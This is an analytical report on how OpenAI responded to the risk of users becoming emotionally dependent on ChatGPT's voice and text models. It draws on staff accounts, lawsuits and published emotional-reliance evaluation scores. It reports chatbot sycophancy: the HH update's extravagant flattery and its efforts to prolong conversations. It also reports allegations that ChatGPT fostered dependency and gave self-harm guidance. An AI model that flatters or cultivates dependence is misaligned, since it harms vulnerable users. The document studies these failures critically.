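The reaction to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's text model in August 2025 shows that strong attachment does not require a voice. Many users protested, and some wrote about GPT-4o as though they had lost a friend or partner. Advanced Voice Mode still ran on GPT-4o, so users had lost the model they typed to or heard through Standard Voice.

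Public protests are a poor guide to how many users relied emotionally on GPT-4o, since contented and indifferent users don't post, and some of those who complained wanted the model back because it suited their work. OpenAI had better evidence from a survey in November 2024, nine months before it took GPT-4o away. Both heavy and ordinary users of voice mode appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress.

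## Accounts from OpenAI staff and from lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation is the best source on whether anyone inside the company argued for acting on the link between heavy use and dependence, a question OpenAI's release notes don't address.

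Employees whom OpenAI cleared to talk and those who spoke anonymously both have reasons to slant their accounts. The former may want the company to look careful, and the latter may want public support for a position that lost out at work. For several of the more disputed claims, Hill and Valentino-DeVries at least say how many employees they relied on.

### How the first study began

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Advanced Voice Mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. During the demonstration in May 2024, the voice became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers with early access then thanked the chatbot more often and told it they would miss it. The basis for this comparison is unclear, and thanks are weak evidence of a bond, since people in the 1990s were polite to computers that only displayed text.

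The subject was new to the company, and a researcher on the project told the Times that the work was like "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". Phang and colleagues write in their abstract that they focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which fits the employees' account of how the study began.

People in a position to know have now said that the voice feature was the reason for the study, which strengthens the case for a testing effect. But if the feature and the testers' reactions prompted the study, then it and the published warning came from the same concern. Staff might well have run the study even if OpenAI had left those six paragraphs out of the system card.

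OpenAI's employees had argued about emotional dependence as early as 2020, when Replika was building its companions on the company's language model. Use of Replika grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to examine it more closely. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

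Replika and OpenAI eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger, who spoke to the Times under her own name, said some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, which is a wider problem than voice. Still, the 2021 outcome looks a lot like the voice launch three years later, because OpenAI wrote a rule about erotic material after a debate about companionship and manipulation.

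### The proposal to suggest breaks

The safety researchers told the Times that one idea from the study was to nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. This was consistent with the finding that heavy use was associated with dependence, whether people talked or typed.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for the feature. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea then lapsed for months.

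The sceptics had reason for doubt, because the March paper's main result about voice did not hold up in revision, and nobody could tell whether heavy use caused dependence. But a reminder is easy to build and users can ignore it, so OpenAI needed much less evidence for one than for a restriction such as a cap on hours.

According to the Times, the researchers hesitated, some colleagues had doubts, and the proposal "fell by the wayside". That sounds more like neglect than refusal, since the account doesn't describe anyone turning it down. The product team quite possibly never had to give an answer.

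OpenAI returned to the idea of break reminders after reports that ChatGPT had badly affected some users. It announced the reminders on 4 August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025), about four and a half months after it published the study. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post of 26 August, OpenAI said the reminders were already in use during "very long sessions".

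According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI uses the notice to tell users that they have been chatting for a while and ask whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep Chatting" and "This Was Helpful". Neither Madhyamam's explanation for the change nor OpenAI's involves the voice. Madhyamam connected it with press reports, including one in the New York Times that June, about people who had made ChatGPT their confidant and sometimes adopted unrealistic beliefs. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave "having done what you came for".

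The voice feature prompted a study that gave researchers the idea for break reminders, which OpenAI eventually built. The reminders are the best candidate for a change in ChatGPT's design that resulted from the voice feature, though only indirectly. Reports of severe harm came just before the decision to add them, and might have led to break reminders without any study, since the idea is fairly obvious.

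The reminders also don't work well in spoken conversation, because someone talking to ChatGPT with the phone in a pocket could easily miss a notice on the screen. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI gave subscribers near-unlimited use of voice mode.

### Impressions and usage figures

A dispute over GPT-4o's text replies in April 2025 suggests how safety concerns could conflict with what users preferred. OpenAI was testing several candidate updates to the model on samples of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH's replies felt off because they flattered users extravagantly and did too much to keep the conversation going.

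OpenAI released the HH update on 25 April and decided two days later to withdraw it, after users complained about its flattery. The company concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It went back to an update from March, although Altman's description of the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying" also covered that one.

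The Model Behavior team had only an impression to set against its colleagues' numbers. The people who noticed testers saying goodbye to the voice in 2024 were in a similar position, with a few remarks and no measurements. The decision about the text model makes it more plausible that a concern without a measurement also carried little weight in OpenAI's decisions about voice a year earlier, though one case can't establish that.

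OpenAI still wanted to increase usage after it introduced the reminders. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. One goal in a memo linked to the message was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

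In its August post, OpenAI had written that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". The two statements are technically compatible, because someone can open ChatGPT every day for two minutes. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company watches whether users return because that shows the product is useful. But a person who relies on ChatGPT emotionally also returns every day, and OpenAI can't distinguish that person from someone who finds it useful by counting daily users.

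### How long staff had to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post in July 2024 and the Wall Street Journal that September reported that OpenAI's safety staff had little time to test GPT-4o before its May launch. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes similar allegations. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the lawsuit after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May to beat a Google event by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

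The Raines also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. They quote an unnamed employee as saying the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". They say OpenAI's preparedness team admitted that the testing was "squeezed".

These accounts all concern the text launch of 13 May, not the voice launch eleven weeks later. Red teaming ran from March to June, so testing can't have been limited to the alleged week. The allegation more likely refers to the final evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, whose scorecard is dated 8 May.

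If the allegation is true, OpenAI timed its testing of the model around a competitor's schedule, which is a reason to doubt its later assurances about the voice. But the company would probably not have learned much about attachment from more testing in May, because the framework didn't cover it.

The Raines connect the rushed launch with the departure of Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks from AI. Leike wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is a stronger witness than an unnamed insider, but the specific complaint they quote from him is that his team was short of computing power for its research. That doesn't directly concern whether people might grow too fond of a voice.

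Later complaints repeat this account. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes both the single week of testing and the remark about the party. Readers who see the quotation in several complaints may think that many employees said it, but it comes from one person.

### The warning in the lawsuits

The system card looks very useful to anyone suing OpenAI over emotional dependence. The Raines say California law requires a manufacturer to warn consumers of dangers that were "known or knowable" when it distributed the product. OpenAI said in August 2024 that people might come to depend on its model, and Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly the next month.

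The Raines allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with "features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency" and understood that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance". "Emotional reliance" is OpenAI's own term, but the Raines don't cite the system card's warning or trace the term to any document.

The Raines rely on other evidence to argue that the company knew of the danger. They point to warnings from safety staff and to OpenAI's moderation software, which they say flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They also quote Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

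Their lawyers cite the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. They say GPT-4o is listed there with a perfect score on a self-harm test that used single questions and 73.5% on one that used longer conversations. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions. OpenAI's account in the GPT-4o card complicates that inference, because testers held extended conversations with the model, though they were exploring it by hand rather than scoring it.

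One possible reason for leaving out the 2024 warning is that it was mainly about voice, while Adam's messages, as his parents quote them, appear to have been typed. The warning's passage on memory and over-reliance is the closest to the case, as the Raines make a similar accusation about "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details". They present memory as having arrived with GPT-4o, although the feature was slightly older than the model.

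The warning could also have hurt the Raines' case. They allege that "no warnings or disclosures alerted users to psychological dependency risks", and OpenAI could have replied that the system card was such a disclosure. That reply would be weak, because hardly any teenager or parent reads a technical report about a language model. Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, words the claim more carefully in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). He alleges that OpenAI distributed the product "without a single warning to consumers", and a system card is arguably not addressed to consumers.

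Many of the plaintiffs want to prove that OpenAI intended users to become dependent, not only that it knew they might. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "foster emotional dependency". Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in a group of suits reported by Fortune (2025), said the company designed it to "emotionally entangle users". The system card is poor evidence of that intent, because a company that foresees dependence and carries on may be careless without having aimed for it.

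State governments have since sued OpenAI as well. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company of using memory to simulate a "personal" connection and draw people further into using ChatGPT. On 14 October, eight more states sued, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these eight suits have the same lawyers and share long identical passages, so they make roughly the same arguments.

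The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' flattery and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was building dependency, which is close to what OpenAI warned about in 2024. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states point to whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. The states could contrast the system card with the company's reassuring advertisements, while OpenAI could cite it as proof that it had been open about the risk.

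None of these allegations has been proven in court. The Raines and the State of Florida make most of their allegations about OpenAI's inner workings "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe them but don't know them first-hand. The lawsuits may still produce better evidence than any newspaper has, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages. If someone at OpenAI asked for a less humanlike voice in the spring of 2024 and a manager refused, the public would probably find out through such an order.

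OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. In its August post, published the day the Raines filed their suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also wrote that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response to the eight states, in which the company said that no system can be perfect and listed safeguards already in place. OpenAI's researchers had once been unsure how hard to push for one of these safeguards, the break reminder.

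## Emotional-reliance tests in later OpenAI releases

OpenAI first published a score for emotional reliance on 27 October 2025, almost fifteen months after warning that ChatGPT's voice might cause such reliance. That score was for a text model. OpenAI did not publish one for ChatGPT's voice until it released GPT-Live in July 2026. On prompts from real users, the new voice scored lower than the one it replaced.

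### The first test, for text

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default text model, with the 3 October update, which OpenAI had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI ran both on a set of difficult prompts and had another language model grade the replies. Each version's not-unsafe score is the share of its replies that don't break the relevant policy, which here covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

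The August version scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so the share of failing replies fell from 49% to 2%.

OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the result doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies in August 2025 encouraged dependence. Testing on such cases gives the existing model a low score and makes almost any change look like progress. OpenAI's estimate for the distress work as a whole was also more modest, a reduction of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of what it wanted. But the choice of cases alone can hardly explain a rise of 47 points, so the retraining probably did change how the model answered.

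According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI, which had written in 2024 that it still needed to define the risk, now had a policy, a test and a model that did better on the test.

It is less clear that the 2024 warning led to any of this. The addendum presents the test as part of OpenAI's work on mental and emotional distress and does not mention voice or the GPT-4o card. The work also followed the Raine family's lawsuit and a summer of press reports about harmed users. The update did little for people who used ChatGPT by voice, because voice sessions still ran on GPT-4o.

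### A changing test

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added emotional reliance to the standard pre-release checks. It also gave the August version of GPT-5 Instant a score of 0.688, up from the 0.507 reported earlier. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, and the changes to this one removed more than a third of the model's failures, so scores are comparable only within a single card.

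The table includes only such comparisons. "Fixed" means the model writes the next reply in a prepared conversation, and "simulated" means it holds a whole conversation with a program playing the user.

| Card | Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed | GPT-5 Instant (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Fixed, revised | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
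| November 2025 | Fixed, revised | GPT-5 Thinking: 0.812 | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 0.785 |
| July 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.5: 0.915 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Simulated | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August): 0.961 |
| August 2026 | Users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.937 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August): 0.921 |

After the first big gain, the newer model did worse in four of the five comparisons, though mostly by small amounts. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor, failed about four times as often as the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI reported the decline and promised to investigate, but still released the model.

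For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also measured replies in live use by giving the new models to some users and comparing the results. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test, but in live use it did better on emotional reliance, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI says the results differ because the two methods measure different things. The fixed conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, so they test whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. Most real conversations never reach that point. The live comparison is limited because bad replies are so rare that a small trial catches few of them.

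Willison found the GPT-5.1 document frustrating because it gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the category names. Neither addendum includes sample conversations for emotional reliance, so outsiders can't check whether the grader classifies unhealthy attachment the way they would.

In 2026 OpenAI turned to simulated conversations to test its text models, a method described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A realistic but deliberately difficult simulated user talks with the model about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm, and responds to what the model says. A grader then checks all of the model's messages, not only the last. Checking the whole conversation suits emotional reliance better than checking a single reply, since attachment grows over an exchange.

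The score is the share of messages that comply with the policy, so a long conversation can include a violation even when the score is high. At GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.953, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about one violation on average. The test conversations are meant to provoke failures, so this is not the rate for ordinary use. Scores rose from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.953 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 0.915 for GPT-5.5.

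OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a drop in the model's emotional-reliance score as not statistically significant, and OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-Live two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, noted that the company's measures in this area test only whether the model violated policy. A reply can therefore pass without helping a lonely user find other company.

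OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update, adds a separate test for users under 18, for whom the policy on emotional reliance is stricter. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In the simulated conversations with no age limit, the August version of Sol failed 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in bad replies on emotional reliance when it tested the new model with live users.

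OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both in simulated conversations and for users under 18. It also gives the plainest public statement of the rule for adults, which is that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added to the card later that month, did about as well as their predecessors in the simulations.

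### What OpenAI changed in the voice

Because GPT-Live listens while it speaks, it decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. OpenAI said it makes talking with AI "feel much more like having a real conversation". The larger GPT-Live-1 became the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for both models.

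Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw the release as a step towards people mainly talking to AI instead of typing. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week were already using features like Voice and Dictation, though that figure includes people who only dictate text and never hear a reply.

OpenAI judged its new voice, GPT-Live-1, partly on how pleasant and natural it was to talk to. People held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the new voice and the older Advanced Voice Mode, and compared them on flow, interruptions and overall preference. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, they preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time; for the mini version, the figure was 69.2%.

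OpenAI points out that when GPT-Live hands a harder question to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch), the result reflects that model's safety training. This probably matters little for emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that testers in 2024 told ChatGPT they would miss it. GPT-Live would most likely answer such a remark itself, since it doesn't call for a web search. A good emotional-reliance score for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence about GPT-Live, which needed its own test.

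### The GPT-Live scores

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on two sets of prompts and compared each model with its predecessor in Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). The table lists every score OpenAI published, with the predecessor's score first in each cell.

| Category | Real prompts: AVM → GPT-Live-1 | Real prompts: mini models | Synthetic prompts: AVM → GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: mini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
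| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
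| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

These numbers are rates of acceptable replies, so GPT-Live-1's score of 0.82 means that 18% of its replies broke the policy. The Batch mistakenly describes them as rates at which the models flagged disallowed content.

On real prompts, emotional reliance was the only category in which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor. It was also the worst category for both new models, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had done worst on illicit behaviour, which OpenAI has since improved greatly. The mini model, which free users get by default, failed more than a fifth of the real prompts on emotional reliance, the same rate as the model before it.

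Results were much better on the synthetic prompts, where failures on emotional reliance fell from 28% to 9% for the larger model and from 28% to 11% for the smaller one.

OpenAI built the first set from recordings of users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. It removed personal information, transcribed the audio, then generated the new model's replies and graded them. For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its own safety policies, focusing on borderline and rare cases, and converted the text to speech as input for the model.

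OpenAI expects the results to vary because real conversations are often more ambiguous than synthetic prompts, have a longer history, and may include a user who keeps pushing the model towards a bad answer. The failures can also be subtler and less severe. Synthetic prompts tend to present the problem clearly because they are written to test a rule. OpenAI accepts that doing well on them "may not translate to production behavior".

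Emotional reliance seems especially likely to show this gap. A synthetic user might announce that ChatGPT is the only friend they need, a cue that a trained model will recognise, while a real user might chat about the dog and the neighbours for forty minutes and mention near the end that they have stopped answering their sister's calls. Another possible problem is that the synthetic prompts resemble what the model was trained on, since OpenAI's policies presumably shaped both.

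In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that safety tests for mental-health chatbots rely mainly on small simulated sets with an unknown relation to how people really write. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes such a chatbot, so they have an interest in the matter, but GPT-Live's results illustrate the problem well. The larger model got better on one of the two sets and worse on the other. The real prompts deserve more weight in judging what happens to users.

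### Was the fall on real prompts just chance?

OpenAI calls the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 a "slight regression" and says it isn't statistically significant. The fall means that the failure rate rose by half, from 12% to 18%. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, so readers can't check whether chance could easily produce a rise that large.

The difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 prompts per model, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. If the models were equally good, the best estimate of their common failure rate would be 15%, midway between the two rates. With *n* prompts per model, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how large a gap chance tends to produce, would then be √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ *n*). A gap reaches the 5% level when it is 1.96 times its standard error, so *n* comes from solving 1.96 × √(0.255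 ÷ *n*) = 0.06.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 23% of the time with 100 prompts per model, but less than 1% of the time with 500. Because OpenAI rounded its scores to two decimals, the real gap could be anything from five to seven points, which puts the threshold between 200 and 390 prompts.

The samples probably weren't independent, though, since both models seem to have answered the same prompts. A better test would use only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed. If GPT-Live-1 also failed half of the prompts that AVM failed, for example, about 190 prompts would be enough for significance. OpenAI doesn't say which test it used or what significance level it required. But if its remark is right by ordinary standards, the set can't contain more than a few hundred prompts on emotional reliance, and may contain far fewer.

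That makes the remark much less reassuring than it sounds. With 100 prompts, a test would miss a real rise from 12% to 18% almost four times out of five. The plausible range for the change would run from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 16. "Not statistically significant" here means that OpenAI couldn't tell whether the new voice was worse. It doesn't mean that the two voices were equally safe. (The synthetic gain of 19 points for the larger model is so big that about 30 prompts per model would make it significant.)

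OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases that AVM was not yet handling well, which makes the fall a little more worrying. Another model of the same ability should score higher than AVM on these prompts, because its own weak points are mostly elsewhere. GPT-Live-1 had this advantage on emotional reliance and still scored lower.

The advantage may have been small, since AVM passed 88% of these prompts, which is surprisingly high for a set drawn from its own weak points. OpenAI may have improved AVM after collecting the prompts, or counted a reply as less than ideal even when it broke no rule. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on a second try. The synthetic prompts similarly favor GPT-Live, because OpenAI aimed them at areas where its existing models were weakest. Some of the gain there would probably disappear on a neutral set.

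OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of prompts and a margin of error for each score. It published such margins for some of the security tests in the GPT-6 Astra card.

### What the scores leave out

In 2024 OpenAI graded spoken replies mostly from transcripts, which lose the tone of voice. The GPT-Live card describes its tests as "voice-native", and they are an advance in one respect, because the prompts reflect how people really talk to ChatGPT. But OpenAI does not describe any grading of how the replies sound. For the real prompts, it also does not make clear whether the model heard the recordings or only received the transcripts.

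Tone is a bigger part of the product than it was in 2024. GPT-Live says "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is speaking, as people do to show attention. A murmur of sympathy after a sad story is the sort of humanlike cue that OpenAI suspected of making people attached, but it breaks no content policy, and a grader reading the words would have no reason to mark it down. The grader could also miss a tone that puts people off. During the preview, Willison found that the model kept interrupting to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes, including a question about where owls go before dusk. He thought this was rude and condescending.

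He reported the laughter to OpenAI, which seems to have made some adjustments, and it became less frequent. So the company can change how the voice behaves within weeks of a complaint, though it is harder to complain about a voice that is too comforting.

OpenAI now tests its text models on long conversations with simulated users, but the GPT-Live card, published the day before the GPT-5.6 card, reports no such test for voice. Some of the real prompts do come with a long history, but none of the tests, for text or voice, tracks a person from one day to the next. OpenAI also excluded multimodal conversations, which presumably include spoken ones, from its forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in ordinary use.

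The main limitation of the scores is that they describe how the model behaves, not how it affects the people who use it. Weidinger and colleagues had pointed out this limitation of such tests in 2023. Someone could still have a model that never breaks the policy as their only company every evening, while one that sometimes breaks it might harm nobody if few people have the conversations in which it fails. The naturalness ratings don't measure these effects either, because a ten-minute conversation on a stranger's phone can't show whether anyone would come to need the voice.

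The score is still useful. It is wrong for a voice model to tell a lonely user that it is all they need, regardless of how the user feels, and OpenAI can train against that behavior. The decline in 2026 is visible only because OpenAI now measures this for voice.

### Safeguards and training

OpenAI checks what the user and GPT-Live say as they speak. When it detects something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. When someone talks about harming themselves, OpenAI offers an expert-vetted crisis helpline. If a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their accounts.

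A spoken message reaches someone who isn't looking at the screen, unlike the break reminders of 2025. But OpenAI does not describe a spoken reminder to take a break. The new safeguards respond to unsafe content at a particular moment, so they suit a suicidal remark much better than a habit of frequent friendly chats, each of which may look safe.

The Batch cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans a portable speaker that works entirely through GPT-Live and learns more about its user over time. If the report is right, the device would combine a humanlike voice with the kind of memory that the 2024 card linked to dependence. On-screen help would also be of limited use, because the device could warn users only through speech.

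The red teaming is more relevant to what the warning changed. OpenAI had internal and external testers try the model before it had any safety training, then in two further rounds as the safeguards improved. It used the early findings to decide where to concentrate its mitigations, and gives sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm as examples. OpenAI is therefore saying that it worked on reducing emotional reliance in a voice model before releasing it, which it never said of Advanced Voice Mode.

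Of all the changes to ChatGPT's voice, this one comes closest to a design change prompted by concern about emotional reliance. It came after the concern arose and addressed emotional reliance, which OpenAI gave as the reason. Its connection to the 2024 warning itself is less direct. OpenAI says it drew on what it had learned from Advanced Voice Mode and on its research into emotional use, both of which trace back to the testers of 2024. By July 2026 OpenAI also faced lawsuits about dependence, which would have been reason enough for the change.

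The size of the effect is uncertain too. OpenAI doesn't say what its mitigation for emotional reliance was, or whether it changed the sound of the voice as well as the words. It writes that later rounds of red teaming "validated" its mitigations as robust, which is hard to reconcile with the model failing 18% of the real prompts on emotional reliance. The testers may have used scenarios more like the synthetic set, where the model did well. The mitigation may also have worked and kept the score from being even lower, since people may have more intimate conversations with a voice they find more natural.

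### No published limit, and a promise to monitor

No public rule required GPT-Live to reach a particular score for emotional reliance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch under the Preparedness Framework, but emotional reliance is not one of the framework's tracked categories. OpenAI writes that it tests whether its text models' underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", so it appears to have an internal standard, but it hasn't published the one for emotional reliance. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have released GPT-Live with a score of 0.72 instead of 0.82.

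At the launch, OpenAI also promised "longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring focused on emotional reliance". OpenAI could use this monitoring to answer the question that the 2024 card left open. In principle, it is better than any of the scores because it would follow people who chose the voice for themselves. OpenAI gave no date for results and didn't say what findings would lead it to change the product.

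No emotional-reliance results for GPT-Live seem to have appeared so far. OpenAI updated its launch post on 31 July, but the update announced inaudible watermarks that identify the voice as artificial. The lack of results doesn't mean much yet, because after the 2024 warning the company took seven and a half months to publish its studies with the MIT Media Lab. At the same pace, it would report on GPT-Live in February 2027.

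OpenAI has already been quicker with its text models. The GPT-5.1 addendum in 2025 and the August 2026 card both mentioned live experiments on emotional reliance at release. OpenAI could make the same comparison for voice while some people still use Advanced Voice Mode, although people who choose to keep the old voice would differ from those who switch. Randomly assigning users to the old or new voice would avoid that problem, but OpenAI would have to do it before it retires the old voice in December 2026.

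## Why a published risk may or may not change a product

Publishing a warning has little effect on a company unless somebody reacts to it. Governments have relied on such reactions for decades, making firms publish facts about pollution, food and finances in the hope that publicity will improve the firms' behaviour. Research on when these disclosures work gives a rough idea of what to expect from OpenAI's warning.

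### From publication to change

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies eighteen disclosure policies and describes the process as a cycle in which a firm publishes information, people use it to make different choices, and the firm notices and changes in response. The cycle can break at any point. People need to see the information when they are making a choice, understand it, and have a real alternative. Their choices then have to affect the firm enough for managers to care, and the managers have to work out why customers are leaving.

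Los Angeles restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the door, so diners see it just as they decide where to eat. Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure policies in detail. They found that only these grades and corporate financial reporting were deeply embedded in the decisions of the organizations making the disclosures. Safety sheets about chemicals in the workplace did much worse. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information, and a worker who understands all of it may still be unable to change jobs or persuade the employer to use another chemical. Employers must give 60 days' notice of large factory closures, but they have almost always made the decision by then.

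The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that disclosure requirements mostly fail because people don't read the information, can't interpret it, and face too many other disclosures. They doubt that simpler wording would help much, because the choices are complicated. They are writing about disclosure that the law requires for ordinary consumers, whereas OpenAI published its system card voluntarily and wrote much of it for specialists. Their criticism therefore applies more to the idea that users would protect themselves after reading the card than to the idea that researchers or journalists would put pressure on the company.

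### Why users put little pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI wrote the warning in fairly plain English, and large news organisations reported it. But a subscriber who read about it in August 2024 could do little with the information, because there was no agreed measure for comparing ChatGPT with a rival and OpenAI had not suggested how much use was too much. Many readers probably also assumed that the risk applied to other people. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that people may underestimate risks they feel they control, such as riding a bicycle. ChatGPT users may feel a similar control because they can close the app.

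Customers who acted on the warning would hardly have hurt OpenAI, because a chatbot that makes people dependent keeps the customers it harms, and they use it more. Suppose ten cautious people each cut their use by five minutes a day after reading the warning, while one person becomes dependent and talks for an extra hour a day. Total use rises by ten minutes a day, so a company judging by that figure would see no reason to change the product.

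Disclosure can also influence managers before any customer reacts. When American law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they had paid attention to the total for the first time. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the press and public responded. Their managers had a specific figure to reduce and knew they would have to publish the next one. OpenAI published no such figure for emotional reliance in the system card, so nobody at the company had to worry about reporting a worse one later.

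OpenAI's managers have had such a number since October 2025, when the company began publishing scores for emotional reliance. This creates a different problem, because firms tend to improve what they have to report. Weil and colleagues write that hospitals that disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow. OpenAI could likewise raise its policy score while the voice became more engaging and people talked to it for longer.

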